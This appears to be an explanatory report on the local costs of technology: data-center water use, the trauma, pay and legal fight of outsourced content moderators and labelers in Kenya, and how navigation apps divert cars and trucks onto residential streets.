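Many data centers cool their servers by evaporating water on site. Evaporating a gallon removes about 2.5 kWh of heat, so a data center that gives off 100 MW and relies entirely on evaporation loses about 940,000 gallons a day. It must withdraw more than that because evaporation leaves salts behind, which the operator has to flush out. If three-quarters of the water evaporates, the data center withdraws about 1.25 million gallons a day and sends the remaining quarter to the sewer.

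The power plants that supply the data center use water too, often in another river basin. According to Macknick and colleagues, an efficient gas plant with cooling towers typically consumes about 200 gallons per MWh and a coal plant with towers almost 700, while wind turbines use almost none. Supplying 100 MW for a day would consume about 480,000 gallons at the gas plant or 1.6 million at the coal plant. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated in 2024 that US data centers consumed about 17 billion gallons on site in 2023, and that generating their electricity consumed about 211 billion. The second figure is too high to come from gas and coal plants alone, so it must include evaporation from hydropower reservoirs, which would lose water even without data centers.

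An operator can save water by cooling with air, but this usually takes more electricity. If air cooling raised the example data center's power use by 10%, a gas plant supplying the extra power would consume another 48,000 gallons of water a day, far less than the 940,000 saved on site. Saving the host community's water this way would expose people downwind of the gas plant to more exhaust.

Annual totals can hide how much water a data center uses on its peak days. Suppose the same data center cools by evaporation only on the 60 hottest days of the year and with air on the rest. It consumes about 56 million gallons a year, an average of 155,000 a day. But on a hot day it still needs six times that, when residents are also watering their gardens. A water utility has to build pipes, pumps and treatment plants for the peak day, and it recovers the cost from its customers much as an electric utility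 does. Governments can also limit what companies build where water is scarce, as the Malaysian state of Johor has done by restricting the most water-intensive data centers.

The Dalles, a small city in the dry country east of Oregon's Cascade Mountains, has unusually good records of data center water use. *The Oregonian* reported in December 2022 that Google's data centers there used about 355 million gallons in 2021, more than a quarter of the city's water use. Their use had nearly tripled in five years. These figures measure the water delivered to Google, including some that went to the sewer, and don't show how much the data centers needed on the hottest day.

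Residents learned how much water Google used only after a legal fight of about 13 months, in which the city argued that the figures were Google's trade secrets. In November 2021, during the fight, the city council approved an agreement for Google to pay $28.5 million for improvements to the water system. The agreement kept much of the construction cost off other customers' water bills, but residents had to judge it without knowing how much water Google was already using.

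## How moderation and labeling work is sent abroad, and what recourse workers have

Moderators in Nairobi used to do most of Facebook's content moderation for Africa. They worked for Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing company, Hellerstein (2023) reported in *In Nairobi’s Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech*. One of them, a former university science teacher, saw his friends' faces in the material he reviewed within weeks of starting. Many former moderators say the job caused them lasting psychological harm. Ngugi (2026) writes in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* that their lawsuits test whether Meta, Facebook's owner, can avoid responsibility because it never formally employed them.

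### How the contract chain works

A platform or AI company signs a contract with an outsourcing firm, which hires and supervises the workers. The Decoder describes a less formal arrangement, in which subcontractors for Chinese AI companies run teams of Kenyan labelers through WhatsApp groups. It reports that each person may handle 26,000 videos a day, which leaves less than two seconds per video even in a 12-hour shift.

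Moderators have to meet the client's demands as well as handle its content. Court records described in *The human cost of keeping social media clean* (Odongo, 2026) show that moderators in Nairobi at first had 70 seconds to review each item and later had 50. Over seven hours at the screen, that raises the load from 360 items to 504. Within the time limit for each item, a moderator had to read or watch it, look for violations, decide and apply a label.

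Platforms' secrecy requirements also extend to their contractors' workers. *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* (Muthoni, 2026) reports that Sama's workers signed nondisclosure agreements and that an exit form bound them to silence for five years after they left. Platforms have fair reasons to protect their users' private material, but Odongo found that many moderators could not explain to a therapist what was making them ill.

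Workers are contracted to the outsourcing firm, and the client does not take on an employer's duties. Meta denies being the moderators' employer. According to the papers Muthoni describes, medical cover was about 50,000 Kenyan shillings ($390) per moderator, though some had 75,000.

Job security depends on the client as well. Fairwork (2025), a research project that scores companies on working conditions, found that Sama now matches the length of its fixed-term contracts to the client's project. That is better than the short rolling contracts it used before, but the job still ends when the client leaves. Sama pays no severance when a fixed-term contract expires. Workers between contracts are "on the bench", waiting without wages or benefits for a possible renewal.

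### Why automation has not ended the work

Platforms use models called filters to estimate how likely a post is to break a rule. To train a filter, people label many examples as acceptable or not. The platform then sets an upper and a lower cutoff. Software removes posts that score above the upper cutoff and leaves up those that score below the lower one, and people review the rest. People also handle appeals, check samples of the filter's decisions, and label new examples when the rules or users' slang change.

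Suppose a platform receives 100 million posts a day and its filter handles 99.5% of them without human review. At 50 seconds each, reviewing the other 500,000 takes almost 7,000 hours, or about 1,000 people working seven hours each. If a better filter handles 99.75% but the number of posts doubles, the platform still needs about 1,000 reviewers.

In August 2025, TikTok said that automated systems made more than 85% of its removals for rule violations. It was then planning to cut hundreds of moderation and safety jobs in the UK and move some of the work to other European offices. The 85% figure doesn't measure how much of the labor was automated, because the posts left to human moderators are usually the hard ones, which take longer to review.

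AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya's Content Moderators* (2026) includes an account from a moderator from Ethiopia's Tigray region. During the war there, he said, software flagged very ambiguous posts, and people had to tell hate speech from news. Wherever the office is, that work takes someone who knows the language and the conflict, and such a person may well have family caught up in it.

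AI has also created new work of the same kind. Time magazine reported in January 2023 that OpenAI had paid Sama to label passages describing sexual abuse and violence, to train a filter to recognize them. More recently, Sama's workers labeled video from Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses. HapaKenya (2026) reported that footage from around the world went to Nairobi for review and often traumatized the people who watched it. On March 31, 2026, Kenya's data protection commissioner confirmed an investigation into the glasses.

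When Sama stopped moderating in March 2023, Meta kept 1,500 of Sama's staff on data labeling, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. One labeler told the court that everything on his screen was sexual from his first day, so a count of moderators alone would miss many of the people who see such material.

### The evidence of psychological harm

The largest set of medical evidence comes from a lawsuit by 185 former Facebook moderators in Kenya. Ian Kanyanya, the head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital, diagnosed more than 140 moderators with severe post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), generalized anxiety disorder and major depressive disorder. Odongo reports that 81% of the people evaluated had severe or extremely severe PTSD, and that symptoms persisted at least a year after they left the job. At least 40 were misusing alcohol, drugs or medication.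 Kanyanya concluded that the work was the main cause.

If Kanyanya evaluated 140 people, about 113 had severe PTSD, or at least 61% of the 185 claimants. The rate among all moderators is probably lower, because people who are ill have more reason to sue. Kanyanya also had no comparison group, and some moderators came from countries at war and may have arrived with trauma. The diagnoses are strong evidence that many of these workers are seriously ill, but weaker evidence of how much illness the job causes.

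Ruth Spence and colleagues at Middlesex University surveyed 213 moderators for a 2024 paper and found moderate to severe psychological distress in more than a quarter. Moderators who saw disturbing material more often were more distressed, as would be expected if the material causes the distress. This link was weaker among those with supportive colleagues. The researchers surveyed each moderator only once, so they can't tell who was distressed before taking the job.

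Evidence on labelers comes mostly from small samples. For *The poverty of ethical AI*, Muldoon, Cant and colleagues (2023) did fieldwork at three of Sama's centers in Kenya and Uganda to test the company's claim to help poor workers, and heard alarming accounts of low wages. In 2026 an association of Kenyan data workers ran a survey with WageIndicator, a group that collects pay data. *Life After Meta* (WageIndicator, 2026) reports that six in ten respondents found the work mentally exhausting. Only 57 people responded, during mass layoffs, so the results reflect that period better than a normal year.

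Constant measurement adds to the strain. Workers told AlgorithmWatch that software scored them on tasks per hour, accuracy, decision speed, idle time and attendance, and that these scores affected bonuses, shifts and contract renewals. They had little chance to appeal. The moderator from Tigray said that ambiguous posts lowered his scores and his bonus. AlgorithmWatch collected this testimony anonymously, partly through encrypted messaging groups, and does not say how many workers responded, so the testimony cannot establish how common each practice is.

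### What workers earn and what clients pay

The figures below come from different groups of workers and count pay in different ways.

| Pay | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Meta moderators in Kenya | About $2.20 an hour | Claim by the 185 moderators (Muthoni) |
| Meta moderators in other countries | $18–20 an hour | Same claim |
| Lowest salary at Sama in Kenya, August 2025 | $238 a month | Fairwork |
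| Data workers in Kenya, 2026 | About $170 a month for women, $200 for men | 57 responses, main employer or platform only (WageIndicator) |

Sama's lowest salary comes to about $1.22 an hour for a 45-hour week. Fairwork confirmed that Sama pays more than the legal minimum, and on time. Sama says it bases its salaries on a standard method for estimating a living wage, but the company leaves out the cost of feeding dependents, which that method includes. Workers told Fairwork they lived "hand to mouth" and sometimes relied on loans.

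The gap between what a client pays and what the worker receives is more specific to outsourcing than the gap between Kenyan and American wages, which would be large in almost any industry because living costs and alternative jobs differ. Time found that OpenAI's contracts paid Sama $12.50 an hour, while workers took home between about $1.32 and $2. Sama replied that some could earn up to $3.74 and that the $12.50 also covered benefits, supervisors and infrastructure. Because of those costs, the difference isn't all profit.

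A contract at that price could also pay for later treatment. If half of a firm's moderators eventually needed care costing $3,000 each, and the average moderator worked 4,000 hours before leaving, an extra 38 cents an hour would cover it, which is 3% of the $12.50 hourly price. But a client that workers can't sue has little financial reason to offer the money, and an outsourcing firm that adds it to its bid may lose the contract to a cheaper rival.

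### The companies' replies and the case for the jobs

Meta, Sama and Majorel, another contractor that the 185 moderators are suing, deny the claims and say professionals at the workplace looked after moderators' mental health. The moderators say they had no dedicated psychiatrists. Both accounts could be true, since a workplace can have counselors and still leave people without treatment for PTSD. When Sama left moderation in 2023, it offered the affected staff 12 months of mental health support. Kanyanya found that symptoms lasted at least a year, which suggests that 12 months may be too short for many.

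Sama has changed some practices under outside pressure. In 2023 it invited Fairwork to assess it, initially scored zero, and then scored 5 out of 10 after making 24 changes. In 2025 the score fell to 3 because Fairwork could not confirm that Sama had carried out seven of its earlier commitments. During the second assessment, Sama made or promised another 22 changes. For example, workers had said that compulsory wellness sessions could fall outside their paid hours, so Sama rewrote its overtime policy to count the sessions as working time.

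Fairwork's evidence is also limited. Sama refused access to its sites and a company-wide survey, so researchers found their 32 interviewees through unions, other contacts and a public call. These methods may have attracted unhappier workers. Fairwork withholds a point when it finds too little evidence that a company met the standard, so a missing point doesn't prove a violation. The assessment covers only labeling because Sama had already stopped doing moderation.

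The best argument for these jobs is that Kenya needs them. Youth unemployment is 11.9%, according to World Bank estimates cited by Fairwork, and President William Ruto has promised a million jobs in IT-enabled services. According to The Star's *Can Kenya attract the outsourcing jobs of the AI future?* (2025), about 35,000 Kenyans worked in outsourcing in 2025, and the consultancy Genesis thought the number could reach 100,000 within three or four years with government help. The workers AlgorithmWatch heard from want the jobs to continue, with better treatment.

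It is less clear whether the jobs lead to better ones. Edwin Mwaura, who has labeled data for eight years, told WageIndicator that ordinary employers don't value his experience. The industry also depends on a few foreign clients. On April 16, 2026, Sama announced that it would lay off 1,108 people in Nairobi because Meta had ended a major contract, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026).

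None of this answers the moderators' complaint, because even the best job available can cause an illness that the wage doesn't cover.

### Suing Meta in Kenya

In 2022 a former moderator, Daniel Motaung, sued Meta and Sama. He argued that Meta set the working conditions and used outsourcing to distance itself from them, according to *Kenya*, a report by SOMO, a Dutch group that studies multinational companies. Sama's moderation work ended in early 2023, and more than 180 people lost their jobs. In March 2023, 43 moderators filed another suit, which later grew to 185 claimants.

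Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no power over it because it was a foreign company that did no business there. A labor court disagreed in Motaung's case in February 2023, and in September 2024 the Court of Appeal confirmed that workers could sue Meta in Kenya. Neither court decided whether Meta had wronged anyone. More than four years after Motaung sued, the moderators still have no final judgment.

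In August 2026, Muthoni reported a new claim by thirty former workers, concerning smart-glasses footage as well as Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. They say they had to watch sexual material, some of it involving children, without warning or support, and that Sama made them redundant after news of the project leaked. They want the court to void the nondisclosure agreements and award each of them 100 million shillings (about $775,000). Those awards would total 3 billion shillings, but the reported claim is for 3.6 billion.

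In the United States, Facebook settled a similar case in about two years. Moderators who worked for its contractors in four states sued in 2018, and in 2020 the company agreed to pay $52 million without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement covered more than 11,000 people. Each was entitled to at least $1,000, and some of those with a diagnosis could receive up to $50,000 more. Facebook also promised tools that mute videos or show them in black and white, and better access to counseling.

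The settlement averaged less than $5,000 per person before legal fees, which was not an especially large sum for the American workers. But they didn't have to spend years establishing that a court could hear their case. The settlement also shows that a company can pay for harm to a contractor's workers without becoming their employer.

In a different case against Meta, two Ethiopians and a Kenyan legal group say its algorithms amplified hateful posts during the Tigray war. *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026) reports that the High Court accepted the case because Facebook had a content review center in Nairobi when they filed it in December 2022. Sama closed the center three months later. The closure didn't end the case, but it may make it harder for future victims to sue Meta in Kenya.

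### Kenya's bill on who answers for outsourced workers

Two months after the Court of Appeal's ruling, Kenya's Senate majority leader, Aaron Cheruiyot, introduced a bill that would shift responsibility for such claims to outsourcing firms. *The Business Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2024* (Mzalendo, 2024) would make an outsourcing firm "responsible for any claim raised by an employee" about the employment contract and bar it from defending itself by arguing that another company had benefited from the work.

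TechCabal's *Kenya proposes new law to hold outsourcing firms liable for employee claims* emphasized the new duty on firms such as Sama. SOMO concluded that workers could still sue Sama but not Meta. The 2024 proposal doesn't expressly bar suits against the client, so a court might still allow one for negligence or a breach of constitutional rights. But Meta could argue that Parliament had chosen to hold only the outsourcing firm responsible.

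In December 2024, Ruto told a public meeting that court cases had troubled Sama and that the company had been about to move most of its operations to Uganda. Now that the law was changing, he said, "nobody will take you to court again on any matter", though workers could still sue Sama under the bill. Cheruiyot said outsourcing companies had asked for the change, while Meta denied lobbying for it.

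One benefit of the bill is that it would recognize people who work remotely for outsourcing firms as employees. Kimani Ichung'wah, the National Assembly majority leader, argued that the existing law assumes a physical workplace and makes it hard for companies to take on remote workers, as allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) reported. Cheruiyot says that Kenya's labor laws would still apply to disputes, according to The Standard's *Fury erupts over Bill silencing tech workers' rights*. But Parliament could have recognized remote workers without making the outsourcing firm solely responsible for them.

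The Oversight Lab, a Kenyan human rights group, and 35 other petitioners asked the High Court to stop the bill, arguing that the Senate had passed it without meaningful public participation. In June 2026 the judge dismissed the case as premature, according to the Kenyan newspaper The Star (2026). Parliament approved the liability changes in August, according to *Accordi poco trasparenti tra Nairobi e le big tech* (Otieno, Chukunzira and Saba, 2026). Opponents can now try again, because they would no longer be challenging a bill that might never pass.

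In November 2026, the Oversight Lab called for compensation for data workers, investigations of the companies and tighter regulation of outsourcing, according to Ngugi. The foreign client and Kenya's government have more influence over the rules than the workers who bear the psychological risk.

### What the workers' associations can do

Kenyan workers have formed several groups. The Data Labelers Association has about 1,100 members and says it met and trained roughly 30,000 workers in six months. The African Content Moderators Union campaigns for psychological support and clearer contracts. There is also a Global Trade Union Alliance of Content Moderators, which matters because a union in one country can't bargain over work that has moved to another.

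These groups have won more attention than bargaining power. Sama now has a written policy that lets workers join a union, but Fairwork found no independent workers' body that the company recognizes. Workers said they feared losing their jobs if they organized. Short contracts make this fear reasonable, because a manager can get rid of an organizer by not renewing the contract. In response, Sama promised to keep a worker's record of complaints out of renewal decisions, but Fairwork could not yet judge whether this works.

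Secrecy agreements are another obstacle, because a union usually gathers complaints and publicizes the worst ones, and a moderator who describes the work may break a contract. The August 2026 claim challenges these agreements. If the court voids them, workers will be able to compare conditions and speak to doctors and inspectors, whatever it decides about compensation.

### Whether stronger rights drive the contract away

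Several large contracts for Meta's moderation and labeling ended after workers complained or won in court. Meta ended some of them, but the contractor Sama chose to leave moderation in 2023. The table compares three cases.

| Work that ended | What had happened before | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Moderation by Sama in Nairobi, March 2023 | Motaung sued in 2022 | Meta said it respected Sama's decision to leave moderation |
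| Moderation by the contractor Telus in Barcelona, 2025, about 2,000 jobs | A Spanish court ruled in January 2024 that a moderator's mental illness was a work injury | Meta moved the work to other sites |
| Labeling by Sama in Nairobi, April 2026, 1,108 jobs | Workers described smart-glasses footage to journalists in February | Sama said that client programs change |

The order of events fits the theory that companies leave when workers gain rights, but doesn't prove it. Companies also end contracts to save money or because a project is over. These three cases were chosen because the work ended, so they can't show how often work continues after a ruling. A proper test would compare similar contracts in countries where courts had strengthened workers' rights and countries where they hadn't, but the companies keep those contracts secret.

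Kenya's own record is mixed. Meta kept its labelers at Sama for 19 months after the Court of Appeal's ruling in September 2024. It then ended the contract less than two months after the smart-glasses reports, according to a BBC account summarized in Ars Technica's *Meta cuts contractors who reported seeing Ray-Ban Meta users have sex* (2026). On timing alone, bad publicity explains Meta's decision better than the right to sue does, but either explanation gives workers a reason not to complain.

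After Meta's moderation work left Nairobi, an investigation cited by SOMO found it in Ghana. The Guardian reported in April 2025 that moderators in Accra, employed by a contractor, described depression, anxiety and substance abuse, and that lawyers were preparing to sue there too. The contractor said it provided strong psychological support. The move seems to have changed who does the work without making it safer.

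A company can influence a government by threatening to leave, even if it ends up staying. Ruto said Sama's plan to move to Uganda was one reason for changing the law, and he didn't wait to see whether the company would leave. Mercy Mutemi, who runs the Oversight Lab, told SOMO that other governments are now scared because they saw what Meta did in Kenya. US states that use tax breaks to compete for data centers also face the risk that companies will go elsewhere.

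### Rules that follow the company

A law that applies to a company wherever its contractors work would be harder to escape. France has had one since 2017. It requires the largest French companies to plan for human rights risks in their operations and supply chains, and people they harm by failing to do so can seek damages in French courts. The French company Teleperformance bought Majorel in 2023, so moving moderation work from one Majorel office to another wouldn't take it outside the French law.

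The European Union's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive will require very large companies to look for and address human rights harms in their supply chains. It will apply to foreign companies with more than €1.5 billion in annual EU sales, which should include Meta. But in December 2025, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone these duties until July 2029 and to drop the EU-wide rule on civil liability. A Kenyan moderator's right to sue in Europe will therefore depend on each country's law.

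The International Labour Organization, a UN agency, began negotiating a convention on platform work in 2025 and scheduled the final round for June 2026. The convention would bind only the countries that ratify it. It is aimed at people who get their work through digital platforms, such as freelance labelers on Remotasks, and may do less for workers with ordinary employment contracts at firms like Sama.

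Clients could act sooner by writing labor standards into their contracts. They have the most power to change conditions, because they set the price, the deadlines and often the rules on secrecy. Fairwork now certifies companies that set such standards for their AI suppliers, with follow-up audits after one to two years. But the scheme is voluntary, and companies that pay for safer work still have to compete with those that don't.

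## How route-planning software moves trucks and traffic onto other streets

Hall Lane in Newtown, Connecticut, is so narrow that two small vehicles can't always pass each other. It typically carries 125 to 150 vehicles a day, mostly local. When an accident slowed traffic on nearby Interstate 84, navigation apps sent 600 drivers down the lane, some in trucks with 50-foot trailers, according to *You Can Get There From Here* in Communications of the ACM. At least three heavy vehicles scraped bottom and needed towing. The town had no chance to approve or refuse this traffic.

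### How an app chooses a route

Route-planning software treats a map as a network of road segments that meet at intersections. It gives each segment a cost, usually the minutes needed to drive it, and looks for the path with the lowest total:

minimize Σ tₑ

Here tₑ is the travel time on segment e, and the sum covers every segment on the path. A well-known method, which Edsger Dijkstra published in 1959, works outward from the starting point, always extending the quickest path found so far, until it reaches the destination. Companies keep their exact methods secret, but most start from this idea.

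Route-planning software updates its travel time for each road segment using the positions of phones running the app. When those phones slow down on a highway, the software raises the times for those segments. If an accident lengthens a stretch of highway from 5 minutes to 20, a parallel side road that takes 12 becomes the best route. The app needs many users to measure traffic this way, and *Integrating ethical, societal and environmental issues into algorithm design courses* (2025) points out that such mass use also brings a lot of traffic to places not designed for it.

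The software's calculation leaves out residents' losses. If two road segments each take two minutes, the software treats them alike, even if one passes a school and the other a warehouse. A company could have its software weigh noise, danger and road wear along with travel time, much as researchers have proposed adding health damage to the price of power when software schedules computing jobs. But the company has little reason to do so, because drivers choose an app to save time and the company doesn't pay to repave the street.

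Jane Macfarlane, who directs the Smart Cities Research Center at the University of California, Berkeley, says excluding small streets is harder than it sounds because the algorithms recalculate routes while people drive and "can't do a whole lot of thinking". Her objection is weaker against a fixed penalty for a street, which adds only one number to each segment. Distinguishing a resident or delivery driver from someone passing through would be much harder, because the software would need to know the purpose of the trip.

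### How many cars should take the side street

Suppose a highway takes 10 + x/100 minutes when x vehicles an hour use it, and a side street always takes 20. If 1,500 vehicles an hour stay on the highway, each trip takes 25 minutes. Once an app shows drivers the side street, they keep switching until both routes take equally long. That happens when 500 vehicles an hour have moved, because the highway then takes 10 + 1,000/100 = 20 minutes. Every driver saves 5 minutes, including those who stayed on the highway, but people who live on the side street get 500 more vehicles an hour.

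A company that tried to reduce everyone's total driving time, instead of each user's own, would send even more traffic down the side street, because each vehicle that leaves the highway speeds up all those still on it.

| Rule | Vehicles on highway | Vehicles on side street | Total driving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No app | 1,500 | 0 | 625 hours |
| Each driver takes the fastest route | 1,000 | 500 | 500 hours |
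| Lowest total driving time | 500 | 1,000 | 458 hours |

Now suppose each vehicle on the side street does harm to residents worth r minutes of a driver's time. The total cost is:

x(10 + x/100) + (20 + r)(1,500 − x)

For values of r up to 20, this is lowest when x = 500 + 50r. If r is 10, the best split puts 1,000 vehicles on the highway, as the app does. If r is below 10, the app sends too few vehicles down the side street, and if r is above 10, it sends too many. When r is 20 or more, no vehicles should take the side street.

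If a driver's time is worth $18 an hour, the 10-minute threshold equals $3 per vehicle. A quiet car may do less than $3 of harm, while a loaded truck could do more. But even when the app's split is the best one overall, drivers get all of the gain and residents bear the harm.

### Where apps send traffic in practice

In an early comparison of routing goals, *Beautiful…but at What Cost?* (Johnson, Henderson and colleagues, 2017) generated about 5,000 trips in each of San Francisco, New York, London and Manila. It compared the fastest routes with scenic and simple ones and, in the two American cities, with routes that avoided high-crime areas. In San Francisco, scenic routes spent about 70% less of their time on highways than the fastest ones. Avoiding high-crime areas moved traffic toward richer neighborhoods there, but tended to move it toward slightly poorer ones in New York.

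Johnson and colleagues found no major side effects in the routes that Google Maps and MapQuest suggested. However, they compared those routes with the fastest ones, which are the routes many residents complain about. They also checked only the directions given at the start of a trip, not later detours, and could not test Waze, the app behind many of the complaints.

More recent evidence suggests that navigation apps don't always push traffic onto side streets. In *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) simulated the morning peak in Florence, Milan and Rome, varying the share of drivers who followed an app. As that share rose, traffic converged on highways and other major roads, which make up only about 6% of the road network. The table shows these roads' share of carbon dioxide emissions from traffic.

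| City | No drivers use the app | All drivers use the app |
|---|---|---|
| Florence | 18% | 36% |
| Milan | 10% | 26% |
| Rome | 26% | 34% |

An app may therefore reduce traffic on many small streets on an ordinary morning and still send heavy traffic down one of them after an accident. The simulation can't show the second effect because the researchers requested routes based on typical traffic and left out accidents and roadworks.

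The benefits also depend on how many drivers use the app. *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps* (Arora, Cabannes and colleagues, 2021) estimated from a simulation of Salt Lake City that Google Maps users cut their travel time by 6.5% and their carbon dioxide emissions by 1.7%. In the heavy-traffic simulation of Rome, four of the six routing services eventually raised emissions by up to 9% as more drivers followed them.

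Google has since tested routing meant to benefit the whole road network, using real drivers. For six months, its software favored routes that avoided about 100 congested road segments in each of ten US cities on some days and routed drivers as usual on others. Arora and Kreidieh (2026) report in *The power of collaboration* that the change altered under 2% of trips. Speeds rose by about 2% on the chosen segments and by about 0.35% across all affected segments, including those that gained traffic.

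In Atlanta, the experiment moved traffic from the central highway to many roads around the edge of the region. Google looked for alternative routes on similar types of road, which probably kept many of these trips off small streets. It reported speeds, fuel use and emissions, but not noise, crashes or air quality beside the busier roads. The experiment shows that a company can steer traffic away from chosen streets across a city, and it could use the same method to protect streets near schools.

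Detours can also jam the streets that receive them. When queues form at the Gotthard road tunnel in Switzerland, navigation systems send drivers through nearby villages, where they block buses, deliveries and emergency vehicles. *Who Breathes the Detour?* (Zeiter, Riehl and Kouvelas, 2026) simulated traffic and air pollution in six villages there to estimate how much pollution residents breathe. In an earlier simulation of a Madrid roundabout, cited in the paper, stop-and-go driving produced 43% more nitrogen oxides than free-flowing traffic on the same route. Counting only the diverted vehicles can therefore understate how much a detour pollutes the air on a jammed village street.

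### Who lives on the receiving streets

In *Socially-Aware Evaluation Framework for Transportation*, Kuncheria, Walker and Macfarlane (2021) simulated about 19 million daily trips in the San Francisco Bay Area under three routing goals. The figures below are for San Jose.

| | Fastest route for each driver | Lowest total travel time | Lowest total fuel use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residential streets' share of vehicle miles | 4% | 5% | 11% |
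| Delay on residential streets | 62 hours | 41 hours | 900 hours |
| Schools near busy roads | 9% | Slightly more | About twice as many |

As in the invented example, minimizing total travel time put more traffic on residential streets than letting each driver take the fastest route. Minimizing fuel use put far more traffic there, so a routing goal that sounds good for the environment could make a neighborhood worse. The fuel model is rough, though, because it uses only the average speed on each road.

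Disadvantaged areas, which the regional planning agency defines by income, race and other factors, have 32% of San Jose's residents. When each driver took the fastest route, these areas had 40% of the vehicle miles and 55% of the delay. Kuncheria and colleagues attribute this to the busy highways nearby. The areas' share of vehicle miles hardly changed under the other two routing goals.

These figures show who lives with heavy traffic, but not who receives the traffic that apps divert. To find that out, the researchers would also have had to simulate drivers without apps. The results for schools come a little closer to showing it. Schools where at least 75% of students belong to minority groups make up 22% of San Jose's schools but 41% of its schools near busy roads. The 41% share rose by at least five percentage points under the other two goals.

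### How trucks differ from cars

A truck driver who uses an ordinary navigation app may end up on a street closed to trucks. According to *How to Report Residential Truck Traffic Due to Improper Route Suggestions*, a page on the US government's GPS website, consumer apps generally don't warn of restricted roads or low bridges, and many truck drivers don't know this. Those drivers may not look for the specialized navigation that exists for trucks.

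*Traffic jam by GPS* (Schade, Savino and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 90 news reports of local problems blamed on navigation technology, most of them from the UK and the United States. Of these, 59 involved traffic redirected by an app, and 21 involved heavy goods vehicles. In 2022, for example, a truck following a navigation system got stuck on railway tracks in the English village of East Farleigh. Because the study included only reports that blamed navigation technology, its counts can't show how common such problems are or how often trucks take unsuitable roads for other reasons.

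Freight companies also use dispatch software to assign deliveries to trucks and set their order, usually to reduce driver hours, fuel use and late arrivals. Warehouse software can set pickup times, which affects how many trucks arrive together and how long they idle. Neither kind of software necessarily takes residents' sleep into account. A schedule can also send trucks past the same houses every night, while a detour around an accident may last only an hour.

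This account of dispatch software is an inference from how the software works. The Italian simulation used private vehicle trips, and neither the San Jose study nor Google's experiment reports separate results for trucks. None of the three tested AI dispatch. Better AI could cut total truck miles, which would help many people, or it could find more shortcuts through neighborhoods.

Truck routes affect health because most heavy trucks burn diesel. The World Health Organization's cancer agency classified diesel exhaust as a cause of cancer in 2012. Research cited by Zeiter and colleagues found that traffic pollution is detectable up to about 500 meters from busy roads, but concentrations typically fall toward background levels within a few hundred meters. Moving a truck route by about 800 meters can therefore change who breathes most of the exhaust.

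Trucks also wear out pavement much faster than cars do. Engineers often estimate this with the fourth-power rule, under which the damage from an axle rises with the fourth power of the weight on it. If a truck axle carries 16,000 pounds and a car axle 2,000, the truck axle does 8⁴, or 4,096, times as much damage. A truck with five such axles therefore wears the road about 10,000 times as much as a car with two:

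(5 × 16,000⁴) ÷ (2 × 2,000⁴) = 10,240

By this rule, one fully loaded truck does as much damage to Hall Lane as ten to twelve weeks of the street's normal traffic, if that traffic is all cars. The same truck running empty, at about 7,000 pounds an axle, does as much damage as 375 cars. The exponent is approximate and varies with the pavement, but a town that counts vehicles and ignores their weight will still badly underestimate the repair bill.

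### What towns and residents can do

Residents have tried putting up their own signs and reporting fake accidents to the apps. Schade and colleagues found that only one of the six attempts by residents they examined worked, compared with 19 of 26 by governments. These numbers come from news reports, so some of the successes may not have lasted.

Newtown made Hall Lane one-way. Berkeley, California, put giant flowerpots in intersections to slow drivers down, which also makes route-planning software less likely to send drivers there because the street's travel time goes up. The Swiss canton of Uri closed motorway ramps and lowered speeds on the motorway after more than 3,000 people signed a petition for protection from the Gotthard detours.

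A town that closes one street may push traffic onto the next. Suppose the side street in the invented example closes, but another nearby street takes 21 minutes. Drivers will switch to it until the highway also takes 21 minutes, which puts 400 of the 500 vehicles on the second street. Newtown's police chief said that Hall Lane's neighbors had not been affected yet.

A town may also lack the legal power to close its streets to this traffic. *Algorithmic navigation reduces route diversity and amplifies emissions inequality in cities* reports that in 2017, apps sent so many drivers through Leonia, New Jersey, that residents could not get out of their driveways. In January 2018, Leonia closed about 60 streets to most nonresidents during rush hours. A state court struck down the original rules that August because the town had not obtained approval from the state transportation department.

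A town can post truck restrictions and enforce them. The maximum federal penalties for ignoring a posted route restriction are $11,000 for a company and $2,750 for a driver, according to the government's GPS page, last updated in February 2025. But to report a violation, residents need the license plate number and the company's name.

A bill from Mitch Bolinsky, who represents Newtown in Connecticut's legislature, would bar navigation companies from proposing routes that take heavy vehicles off commuter routes and onto local roads. The companies wouldn't have to work out which roads are suitable, because regional officials drew up a plan in 2011 that keeps diverted traffic on state roads. The bill was still in committee when Communications of the ACM reported on it.

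### The federal limit on local truck rules

A 1994 federal law bars states and local governments from enforcing rules "related to a price, route, or service" of companies that move freight by truck. Congress wanted to end a patchwork of state regulations that made trucking more expensive. This preemption covers much of what residents near a warehouse might ask for, such as a limit on a company's daily trips or a ban on a particular dispatch schedule.

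The law still lets states regulate vehicle safety and limit truck routes based on a vehicle's size, weight or hazardous cargo. The Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that states may pass their safety powers on to towns, so a town can usually ban trucks above a certain weight from a narrow street. But a separate federal law requires states to give large trucks reasonable access between major highways and freight terminals, so a town that has allowed a warehouse generally can't block those trucks from reaching it.

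The Port of Los Angeles required trucking companies to plan off-street parking for their trucks and to display a phone number for complaints about safety or pollution. In 2013 the Supreme Court unanimously struck down both requirements under the 1994 law, even though the port had written them into contracts instead of passing an ordinance.

Bolinsky's bill would regulate navigation companies, not truckers, but trucking companies could argue that it still relates to their routes. Connecticut could reply that the bill falls under the exception for limits based on weight. The bill's chances in court would probably depend on how closely its final text followed that exception.

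### Self-driving trucks

Self-driving trucks could change traffic near freight terminals because they don't have to stop for a driver to rest. More trucks might run at night, when noise bothers residents most.

As of late October 2026, the federal government was still updating its rules for autonomous trucks, according to *USDOT maps the road ahead for autonomous trucks* (Garner-Bunch, 2026). The Department of Transportation had published a national strategy on September 3. *What DOT's AV Strategy Means for Trucking* (Lockridge, 2026) explains that the strategy changes no regulations and gives the trucks no blanket authority to operate nationwide. The agency that regulates trucking companies is drafting rules for operating, inspecting, repairing and maintaining the trucks.

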